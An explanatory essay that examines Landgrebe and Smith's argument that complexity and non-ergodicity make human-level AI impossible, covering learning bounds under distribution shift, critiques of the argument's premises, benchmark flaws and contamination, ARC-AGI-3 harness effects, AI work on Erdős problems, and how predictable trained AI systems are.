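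A typical player gets about as many tails as heads. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round. After 100 rounds the median player has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the stake, so £100 becomes 52 pence. Only about 14 per cent of players finish ahead. More than half of the group's expected wealth comes from players who get at least 71 heads, roughly one in 60,000.

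Wealth in this gamble is therefore not ergodic, but its growth rate is. The logarithm of each round's factor averages −0.053, both across players and along one player's history. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use the logarithm for this reason, because it turns a multiplying process into one whose averages agree. So we have to ask which quantity is ergodic, and not only which system. (Peters also draws large conclusions about economics, which Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, attribute to elementary misunderstandings. That dispute does not affect the arithmetic.)

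### Training error and true error

The argument about machine learning starts from two kinds of error. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on n emails that people have already sorted. The training error is the filter's average error on those emails:

R_train = (1/n) × (sum of the errors on the n training examples).

The true error is its expected error on a new email from the distribution D, which gives the probability of every kind of email:

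R_true = E_D[error on a new example].

A filter that simply memorised its training emails would have a training error of zero and could still misfile the next message. Developers therefore test the filter on emails that they kept out of training. If those emails are independent draws from D, then with 95 per cent confidence

R_true ≤ R_test + √(ln 20/(2m)),

where m is the number of test emails. A filter that misfiles 2 per cent of 10,000 test emails has a true error of at most about 3.2 per cent. But this guarantee covers only future emails that also come from D.

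Landgrebe and Smith build on that condition, arguing that human intelligence and its surroundings are complex systems, that complex systems are non-ergodic, and that the deployment distribution D₁ therefore always differs from the training distribution D₀. They conclude that even excellent test results do not guarantee future performance. They write the difference as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, which is loose because the union of two probability distributions is not a distribution. They evidently mean that the two differ, or perhaps that deployment includes cases that could never have occurred in training.

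### The bottle of water

The claim that complex systems are non-ergodic depends on what ergodicity means, and Landgrebe and Smith's example confuses ergodicity with two other properties. They describe an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which each molecule will at some time return to exactly its present position. They then add, "in other words", that every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, which is a different property.

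In an ergodic bottle, a molecule that we followed for long enough would spend equal times in equal volumes. Recurrence does not guarantee this. On a billiard table without friction, a ball that bounces straight back and forth between two rails keeps returning to the same points but never visits the rest of the table, so its motion is recurrent but not ergodic over the table. (For a whole bottle, the standard theorem guarantees only a return close to the earlier state, after a time far longer than the age of the universe.) Equal likelihood does not guarantee ergodicity either. If someone scattered the molecules at random and froze them in place, each would have been equally likely to land anywhere, but we would learn nothing about the rest of the bottle by watching one of them.

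Landgrebe and Smith also say that heating, shaking or squeezing the bottle makes the molecules non-ergodic. A single shake changes the water's statistics for a while, but the water then settles down and the long-run average is unaffected. Peters allows for such cases by taking the expectation from the distribution that a system eventually approaches.

Steady heating need not destroy ergodicity either. Lorenz's three equations for a fluid heated from below are chaotic, yet for almost every starting state close to the two lobes, the long-run averages come out the same. Luzzatto, Melbourne and Paccaut, in *The Lorenz attractor is mixing*, credit this result largely to Tucker and prove a stronger one. For any two regions A and B of the phase space,

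P(in A now and in B after time t) → P(A) × P(B) as t grows.

The current state is therefore useless for predicting the state much later. The same property makes the long-run statistics dependable. Nobody can predict which lobe the state will be on at a distant time, but over a long run it spends half its time on each. *An Arrow of Time in Stable Autonomous Generation* (2026) confirms that the system stays ergodic when people record it only at regular intervals, as they do when collecting training data.

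The three equations show that a system can be chaotic, take in energy from outside and still be ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that all organisms and all of inanimate nature generate non-ergodic behaviour therefore needs evidence for each kind of system. The equations are only a model of a fluid, however, and no comparable proof exists for the atmosphere.

### Non-ergodicity, changing statistics and distribution shift

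Training and deployment data need not differ just because a system is non-ergodic. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) gives an example that amounts to tossing a coin once to choose between an endless row of zeros and an endless row of ones. The process is non-ergodic because the average along the chosen row is either 0 or 1, while the average over both possibilities is 0.5. But its statistics never change, and anyone who has seen a few digits can predict the rest.

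Statistics can also change over time when the other two properties are absent. If Leeds had a stable climate, its January temperatures would still differ from its July ones. But its average temperature over many years would match the average over all the weather histories it could have had. If a model were trained on complete years and used for complete years, the mix of days would be the same in both.

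*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of distribution shift alone. A company trains a spam filter on its current users' email and gives it to a new user, who receives different email. Each person's email may be ergodic and have constant statistics, but the filter still has to work on a distribution it was not trained on.

Whether a shift occurs can depend on what the model has to predict. In Peters's gamble, wealth is non-ergodic and its statistics also change over time. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) makes the same point about personal wealth in general. A model that learned the typical amounts of money in the first 50 rounds would be wrong about the next 50. But the factor by which wealth changes each round always takes one of the same two values, with the same probabilities, so a model that learned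 this factor would remain correct. Someone who knows the rules can calculate the exact probability of any outcome after any number of rounds, even though the gamble is non-ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection. They answer that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", because those systems lack its recurrent patterns. The gamble still shows that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling, although it does not show that people can model every non-ergodic process. Their argument must therefore depend on the separate claim that real complex systems lack recurrent patterns.

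Past data do not always fail as a guide to the future of real complex systems. The statistics of Lenski's evolving bacteria kept changing, and no single population's history was a reliable guide to the others. Past data still predicted average fitness fairly well, but they gave no indication that some bacteria would evolve the ability to use citrate.

### Learning without ergodicity

Learning does not always require ergodicity. A non-ergodic process whose statistics stay constant is a mixture of ergodic ones, like the rows of zeros and ones, and each history belongs to only one component. Shalizi and Kontorovich therefore argue that a learner should try to predict only the future of the history that supplied its data. They prove that if n examples are enough to learn each component separately, n examples are also enough to learn the mixture. They mention that Norbert Wiener used similar reasoning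 to argue that weather can be forecast without a full dynamical model.

Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, likewise conclude that ergodicity "is not a vital assumption for prediction". They also show that it is not sufficient, because for any forecasting method someone can construct an ergodic process of zeros and ones, whose statistics don't change over time, on which the method fails. A hidden counter starts at zero and climbs to two. At every later step it either climbs by one or falls back to zero, with equal chances. Each height has a digit attached, and the forecaster sees only the digits. Whoever builds the process works out what the method would forecast when the counter is about to reach certain new heights, and chooses digits that make those forecasts wrong. With a probability of at least one in eight, the method's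 estimate of the chance that the next digit is 1 then keeps being off by about a quarter or more, however long the record becomes.

These processes are contrived, and a different one is needed for each method. Györfi and colleagues note that other methods can make such errors rarer and rarer but cannot eliminate them. A more practical problem is that ergodicity concerns averages over unlimited time. Shalizi and Kontorovich point out that an ergodic process can approach its long-run average arbitrarily slowly. If a system enters some region of its phase space once in 10,000 years, a 100-year record will probably contain no data from that region.

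The results for mixtures require constant statistics, so they do not answer the rest of Landgrebe and Smith's case. Landgrebe and Smith also list evolutionary character and the lack of a stable phase space as marks of complex systems. These features threaten prediction much more than non-ergodicity does, because they mean that the rules or the kinds of parts change. Some theorists now try to do without constant statistics as well. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017), for example, looks for methods that succeed on every process where success is possible.

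### How large can the error on new data be?

When training and deployment data do differ, the guarantee from the test emails no longer applies. That does not mean that the filter will fail. Ben-David and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for this case. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, it is

error on new data ≤ error on old data + d/2 + λ.

Both d and λ depend on the type of filter in use. Any two filters of that type disagree on some fraction of old email and some fraction of new email. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of filters, is d/2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the error rates on old and new email that any single filter of that type achieves.

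Suppose our filter misfiles 2 per cent of old email, d/2 is 5 per cent, and the best single filter misfiles 1 per cent of old email and 2 per cent of new, so that λ is 3 per cent. Then our filter misfiles at most 10 per cent of new email. The proof compares the two filters. They disagree on at most 3 per cent of old email, the sum of their error rates there. Their rate of disagreement can be at most d/2 higher on new email, so it is at most 8 per cent. Our filter can be wrong only where the best filter is wrong or the two disagree, so it misfiles at most 2 + 8 = 10 per cent of new email.

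Developers can estimate d from unsorted email, for instance by training a program to tell old messages from new ones. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if the program can do this accurately, d is large and the bound is loose. This can happen for trivial reasons unrelated to spam. If every new message carries this year's date and every old one last year's, a flexible enough type of filter can separate them perfectly, so d/2 is 100 per cent and the bound is useless. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) reports that such bounds are usually uninformative in practice.

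The bound is also unhelpful when λ is large. If the old users regard newsletters as spam and the new user wants them, no filter that judges only the message can suit everyone. Even if the two sets of email looked identical, with d equal to zero, the filter would still make many errors. Unsorted email is not enough to detect this problem, because λ depends on how the new user would sort it.

Rosenfeld and Garg propose a tighter bound. They search for a simple rule that agrees with the trained classifier on old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. If the correct labels are no worse for the classifier than this rule, the disagreement limits the error. In tests on many sets of images, the bound held almost every time and stayed informative when accuracy fell by as much as 70 per cent. Earlier methods that estimated accuracy directly did well on average but usually overestimated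 it, especially when the shift was large. The new bound relies on the idea that nobody chose the correct labels to defeat the classifier, so it is less reassuring when someone chooses the new cases for that purpose, as KataGo's attackers did.

Rosenfeld and Garg agree with Landgrebe and Smith that no one can bound the error under distribution shift without making assumptions. But training and deployment data almost always differ, and the difference is often harmless. For example, AI weather models forecast ordinary days well in years after their training data end, though they do worse on record-breaking weather. To show that a learning system must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the difference is large in ways that affect the task, and their argument from ergodicity does not measure its size.

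## Does complexity make human-level AI impossible?

The argument from ergodicity is part of a larger case against human-level AI. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody will ever build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), or even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. They define an AGI as an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they don't appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics, but they argue that nobody can use those laws to predict what the brain will do.

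In shortened form, the steps of their argument are:

- A1. Building an AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- B1. Emulating a system's behaviour requires a mathematical model that predicts it.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
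- B4. Therefore nobody can emulate it in software.
- C. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith kept this core argument in the 2025 second edition and added a chapter on the status of physics. The conclusion follows from the premises. A1 is true by definition and B4 follows from the three steps before it, so the dispute is about A2, B1, B2 and B3.

### How good does the model have to be?

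The model in B1 must be what Landgrebe and Smith call "synoptic and adequate". A synoptic model covers the behaviour of the whole system, and an adequate one is accurate enough for engineers to build an AI that does what the task requires. GraphCast is adequate for forecasting pressure patterns a week ahead, but it is not synoptic, because it leaves out individual thunderstorms and much else.

Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, complains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the book's "adequate" means perfect in practice. Rapaport quotes the book as saying that inexact predictions are not sufficient for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable. A self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough, even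 if it had some that no human driver would have.

The argument must hold the model to one standard throughout. Requiring near perfection makes B2 easy to defend but A2 hard to believe, because people manage without perfection. If the model only has to match human performance, B2 becomes a testable prediction about what machines will fail to do.

### Three kinds of impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish technical, physical and mathematical impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, and their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it uses. In December 2022, a few months after the book appeared, a laboratory in California obtained 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet by firing 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it. (The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power station is still far off.)

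Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. Landgrebe and Smith's example is the scallop theorem, which says that a swimmer in a highly viscous fluid can't move forwards using movements that look the same when run backwards, such as a scallop opening and closing its shell. They take the theorem to mean that nothing can swim forwards in such a fluid. But water behaves like a very viscous fluid to something as small as a bacterium, and E. coli swims well in it by rotating corkscrew-shaped filaments. Critics of A2 likewise say that ruling out one method does not rule out others.

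Landgrebe and Smith argue mainly that AGI is mathematically impossible, so no improvement in data, computers or people could produce it. Their examples include the halting problem and the motion of several bodies that attract one another, which no general formula describes. The lack of a formula matters little to spacecraft navigators, because they calculate orbits step by step. In September 2022, for example, NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres wide and 11 million kilometres from Earth.

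### The seven features of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith support B2 and B3 with seven features that they attribute to complex systems. The table applies each one to four systems:

| Feature | Atmosphere | Cell | Finished chess program | Neural network in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution: parts, or kinds of parts, come and go | Little; its mix of gases changes slowly | Yes, over generations | No | Partly; its settings change, but not its kinds of parts |
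| Element-dependent interactions: different parts interact in different ways | Some; ozone and water vapour absorb different radiation | Yes; it has thousands of kinds of protein | Yes, but by fixed rules | Yes; units take on different roles |
| Force overlay: several basic forces of physics act together | Yes | Yes, though gravity hardly matters | In the chip, not in the program | In the chip, not in the network |
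| Non-ergodicity, or no stable phase space | Phase space fixed; ergodicity unproven | Disputed over evolutionary time | Phase space fixed, but a game is not ergodic, since pawns never move back | Phase space fixed, but the end can depend on the start |
| Drivenness: a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | Yes, sunlight | Yes, food | Only the computer's electricity | Electricity and, by analogy, new data |
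| Context-dependence: the boundary with the surroundings keeps changing | Some; it exchanges water and heat with the sea | Yes | No | Yes, if users' reactions become training data |
| Chaos | Yes | In some processes; chance matters too | No; the program receives the exact position | With some training settings |

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith name the first six and do not mention chaos. Force overlay does little to distinguish complex systems from others, because all four basic forces act in any ordinary piece of matter. The strong force holds atomic nuclei together in a steel beam as well as in a brain, and engineers can predict how the beam will bend without modelling that force.

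The last column is a problem for B2, because a network in training has most of the features in some form and still follows explicit equations. Chaos is the easiest to check. Training repeats the step

θ_new = θ − η × L′(θ),

where L is the network's error, L′ is the slope of the error and η sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with a single setting r, whose error is (4/3)r³ − (3/2)r² plus a constant. The slope is 4r² − 3r, and for positive r the error is lowest at r = 0.75. With η = 1, each step gives

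r_next = r − (4r² − 3r) = 4r(1 − r),

which is exactly the novice's chaotic rule for the fish pond. With η = 0.5, training that starts from r = 0.1 settles at 0.75 within a few steps. Developers try to choose step sizes that avoid such instability, but someone who did want a chaotic system could compute one this way.

If drivenness and force overlay count only when they involve real energy and real forces, as Landgrebe and Smith could reply, then the chip has both, and engineers model chips very well. They also note that even "self-learning" models behave deterministically once developers have trained and deployed them. This is a real difference between most products and a brain, but it results from how companies use networks, since a company can keep training a network while people use it.

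It is also uncertain whether the brain has all seven features. Some neuroscientists think a healthy brain operates near the boundary between order and chaos rather than in chaos.

### Does a machine have to emulate a brain?

A2 seems to be the weakest premise. Rapaport separates simulation from emulation. If a person's ability is a function from situations to responses, a machine simulates the ability if it computes that function by any method, and emulates it if it computes the function the way the person does. Two sorting programs, for example, can put a list in the same order by different methods. Rapaport thinks that AI needs only simulation, and since people's abilities vary, a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. AlphaZero reached the top level of chess without copying a chess player's brain.

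Landgrebe and Smith answer this kind of objection by saying that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function. They cite intoxication and psychiatric illness as evidence of how much harm a partial fault can do. Such a fault shows that a part matters in the brain that has it, but does not rule out other designs that could do the same work. Even human brains allow some variation. Surgeons sometimes disconnect or remove half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to speak and attend school.

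Critics also distinguish copying an individual from producing a new instance of a type. A model has to follow a particular hurricane's trajectory to forecast where it will land. A detailed climate model can produce hurricanes that never happened but have realistic winds and seasons, and nobody expects it to reproduce Hurricane Katrina. An AGI would likewise be a new mind, so it would need the right abilities but wouldn't have to think exactly what a particular person would think. A slight disturbance in someone's brain may change what they think about an hour later without making them less intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore stronger against uploading a person's mind to a computer than against building an AGI.

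B1 has a similar difficulty. Landgrebe and Smith argue that an AGI would have to cope with complex systems such as weather, markets and other people, and that it could not do so without adequate models of them. But people don't have adequate models of hurricanes either. They watch the forecast, board up the windows and leave if the authorities tell them to. If that counts as coping, rough models may be enough for machines too. If it doesn't, human-level AI doesn't have to cope with hurricanes, because people don't.

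The 2026 paper's partial answer is that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence means. This describes the ability but doesn't show that a machine cannot have it. Rapaport argues that partial models are necessary as well as sufficient, because a mind that tried to take everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act.

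### Building what nobody can model

In a 2022 review, the AI researcher Walid Saba called Landgrebe and Smith's book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI, but he did not accept its conclusion. He wrote that scientists may yet discover the mathematics that mental processes require, and that even without it, engineers can build systems they cannot model. His example is a program in the language LISP that rewrites itself as it runs. An ordinary computer can run such programs, even though no general method can predict what all of them will do.

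The example weakens B1 less than Saba thinks. The program's initial code and the rules of LISP determine every step, so somebody does have an explicit model of it. But nobody has a shortcut to the outcome, as with the Game of Life.

A trained neural network is a better example of building without a model. Engineers write the learning rule, and training produces a network whose workings they largely cannot explain. Landgrebe and Smith call the result "implicit" mathematics, meaning equations that come from feeding data into a machine rather than from a mathematician's thinking. On this definition, a working network is a mathematical model, so B1 is true of it but no longer an obstacle. The argument then depends on B2 and on whether training can produce a good enough model.

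### Mathematical or merely practical?

Rapaport objects mainly to B2. He distinguishes the claim that people currently know no mathematics that can model complex systems adequately (an "epistemic cannot") from the claim that no such mathematics could exist (a "logical cannot"). He finds that the book asserts the logical claim but supports it with evidence for the epistemic one, as when it refers to "any known type" or "any existing form" of mathematics.

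Landgrebe and Smith argue that modelling the mind would take a discovery even more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and say that Feynman and Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and suggests that physicists before Newton might have said the same about physics. Landgrebe and Smith's book contains no proof about intelligence comparable to Turing's proof about the halting problem. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but that would violate the conservation of energy, and nobody has stated a law that AGI would violate.

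Rapaport also suspects that B2 is true almost by definition. The book describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough to make predictions that are reliable in technology. If "complex" means that, B2 needs no evidence, but B3 becomes circular, because calling the brain complex already means that nobody can model it that well. The book cites a textbook by Thurner, Hanel and Klimek to support its description of complex systems, but Rapaport quotes the same textbook as saying that complex systems are algorithmic.

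In one passage, the book does give what looks like a mathematical reason, claiming that any approximation of a complex system must fail because its results will deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport takes this to be about computing time, but it reads more naturally as a reference to chaos. If so, it applies to predicting trajectories. Approximate models can still give good statistics, as models of the climate and of Lenski's bacteria do.

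### The replies of October 2026

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical arguments for the possibility of AGI. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε, however small. Then there is a neural network

g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b)

that differs from f by less than ε everywhere in the region. A, b and C are the network's settings, and σ is a fixed function that bends the output and must not be a polynomial. If intelligence is a function from inputs to outputs, the argument runs, some network can represent it.

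Landgrebe and Smith reply that the universal approximation theorem does not show that training on limited data will find the right settings for a network. They add that the theorem assumes there is a stable function to approximate, and that it covers this function only on a fixed region. For example, a network that matches x² to within 0.01 for every x between 0 and 1 may give any output for x = 2. These replies are correct. The theorem shows that networks are flexible enough to approximate such functions, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, but it cannot show that anyone will build an AGI.

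The other argument relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in the 1930s that a machine can compute anything a person can work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to nature, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. In quantum physics, an isolated system changes over a time t according to

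U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where H describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant. If the brain is a finite physical system, a powerful enough quantum computer should be able to calculate its future.

Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. The first is that the principle is a conjecture, which is true but does not show that the brain is an exception to it. Their second and best reply is that nobody could obtain H or the starting state for a brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Describing the quantum state of only 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no measurement of a single system can reveal its complete quantum state.

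Finally, they reply that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory and not be a predictive model of an open environment. But a living brain isn't such a model either. A simulation that received the same sensory signals would respond as the person does, so it would count as an AGI by their own definition.

They conclude that the possibility of simulating a brain in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". This concedes much of Rapaport's argument. If the obstacle is that people cannot obtain the models in practice, then AGI is not impossible in the way that solving the halting problem is. It may still be extremely difficult, and the CTD principle does not show how to build it.

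### The case of conversation

Later events could test an earlier version of the argument. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that an AGI must be able to converse and that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality. They named three hurdles they considered insurmountable: dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, it is too varied for anyone ever to collect enough training data, and much of what speakers mean is implicit and cannot be fully recovered from their words.

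Part of the first hurdle is that dialogue lacks the Markov property. A process has this property if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. In conversation, a remark may refer to something that someone said an hour ago. But a modeller can include the history in the state, as chess players do when they keep track of whether the king has moved. Language models use the identity

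P(w₁, …, w_n) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_n | w₁, …, w_(n−1)),

which expresses the probability of a text as a product of the probabilities of each word given all the words before it. The identity holds for every process that produces words, whether or not it has the Markov property. The practical difficulty is estimating the probabilities.

Developers have since estimated them much better than the 2019 paper led readers to expect. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the person 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith had already said that Turing's test is not a useful criterion for AGI, and five minutes of text is far from full generality. But they had also set a more practical standard,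 that a machine should be able to talk about an open-ended variety of topics without the person having to make special efforts. Today's chatbots come close enough to this to make the second hurdle look much lower than it did in 2019.

### Flawed benchmarks

Most of the evidence that AI is becoming more general comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, on which the best systems scored nearly 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some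 reference solutions from memory, which suggests that the problems had been in their training data.

Memorised solutions make a score too high, while tests that reject correct work make it too low. If all 82 flawed problems rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer with no knowledge of the tests would score about 84 per cent. The audit therefore gives reason to doubt the benchmark's scores, but it does not show that the models were poor programmers.

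A harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, draws partly on private code that models are less likely to have seen. When it appeared in 2025, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while similar models scored more than 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that longer and harder tasks explain some of the gap. The comparison is also more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

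They also discuss tests of knowledge and popularity. When researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith connect these cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

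They are careful about what follows. Flawed tests weaken the case for general intelligence, they write, but do not prove that it is impossible. They do make a prediction, however. On tests with held-out, continually renewed material, machines will fail because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process.)

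This prediction is already false if read literally. A vocabulary of 10,000 common words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, so almost any new paragraph contains sequences that are in no model's training data, and chatbots routinely answer such paragraphs. The prediction is more interesting if it concerns new kinds of problem. Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found in 2025 that models' accuracy collapsed on large versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Newer models and tests provide a better check of this.

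### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that test how AI systems handle unfamiliar situations. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that a system receives no instructions and has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not publish the games it uses for the main score, although a company's servers process them during testing.

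ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the same model in September 2026. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game:

| Harness | What the model keeps during a game | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write for itself | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning between requests, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

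In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the effect of the harness on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same two settings, retained reasoning and compression, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official harness.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. This is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent. That is still a large improvement. TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard score. Memory evidently matters a great deal in these games. People remember what they were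 thinking from one move to the next, so letting a model do the same does not seem unfair, but the score then measures the model and its software together.

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described the result as effectively human parity on the benchmark.

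This result counts against the prediction about unfamiliar material. It also weakens the book's claim, made in discussing AlphaGo, that such software could not discover the rules of just any activity. But each game in ARC-AGI-3 is a small, closed world with fixed rules, so it is what Landgrebe and Smith call a logic system. They never denied that machines could master logic systems, so the result barely weakens B2.

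### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which have become a popular test of AI. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, presents a benchmark of 68 of them that were still open in August 2026. Systems have to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

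The problems must be chosen carefully, because some that are listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions in published papers that the main list of problems had missed. Thomas Bloom, who maintains that list, chose the new benchmark's 68 problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report testing five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or two problems.

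Two out of 68 is a low score, but few if any mathematicians could solve two such problems within the 72 hours that each attempt allows. The selection also lowers the score, because it excludes Erdős problems that AI systems had already solved. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI. That count includes solutions that people found without AI and solutions from outside the official test, so it is not a score for any model. The tested models' training data ended no later than June 2026, before any of the solutions existed.

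Other results came from less controlled attempts. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. Its example is the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on ten more results from Astra, with proofs in Lean. With Lean, mathematicians don't have to trust the model's reasoning, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed at that time.

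These proofs are hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper's example of what language models capture, which is mostly correct syntax, because good syntax alone does not settle an open conjecture. But mathematics, like the games, has fixed rules, and Lean can check every attempt exactly. A machine can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, which it cannot do when advising a patient or negotiating a contract.

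### What would count against each side?

One clear success would refute the claim that AGI will never exist, but no number of failures could prove it. A fair test of Landgrebe and Smith's thesis would have to take place in the kind of open environment they describe. Suppose a machine managed a school or a small company for several years while its staff, its customers and the law all changed, and it made no more serious mistakes and received no more retraining than a competent person. B2 would then be false in the sense that matters for human-level AI, even if nobody had a complete model of the machine's surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that nobody had emulated a brain, but A2 would have failed too.

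People who expect AGI should also say what would change their minds. One useful measure is the gap between a system's score on old problems and its score on new ones that people find equally hard. Landgrebe and Smith's view would gain support if scores fell with every new set of problems and recovered only after those problems had leaked into training data. It would also gain support if systems kept improving at games and proofs for many years but stayed unreliable when working among people. Their view would lose support if the gap closed on tasks without fixed rules or exact scores. ARC-AGI-3 and the Erdős problems cannot settle this, because both have fixed rules and exact scores.

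## Can the behaviour of a trained AI system be predicted?

Companies already run AI systems that answer billions of queries a day, and they need to know what those systems will do, whether or not human-level AI is possible. How well anyone can predict this depends on what "AI system" means. The term can refer to a network whose weights (the adjustable settings θ) no longer change, the training that produced those weights, an agent (a network connected to a memory and to tools such as a web browser), or many agents interacting with each other and with people.

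| System | What changes over time | Main obstacles to prediction | What people can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with fixed weights | Nothing inside the network | Too many possible inputs | Every run, exactly if they take care |
| Training | The weights | No good theory of what a network will learn from given data | The whole process, at great cost |
| Agent with memory and tools | Its memory, and whatever its tools act on | Early differences that grow, and unfamiliar surroundings | The agent, but often not its surroundings |
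| Many agents and people | All of the above, and people's habits | Changing rules and reflexivity | Only simplified versions |

A network with fixed weights is a logic system, because explicit equations determine its output. Astral Codex Ten quotes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that anything a computer executes "becomes a process of the logic system which is the computer itself". The network is also complex in the ordinary sense, since nobody can work out its behaviour from the individual weights. Many AI agents interacting with people form a complex adaptive system, like a market.

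### Why a deterministic network gives different answers

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a trained network's calculation is deterministic. Given the text so far, a language model computes a score z for every token that could come next. The program that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities,

P(token i) = e^(z_i/T) / (sum of e^(z_j/T) over all tokens j),

and draws a token at random. T is called the temperature. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 2, the better one has a probability of 88 per cent when T is 1 and 98 per cent when T is 0.5. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so one unlikely word near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

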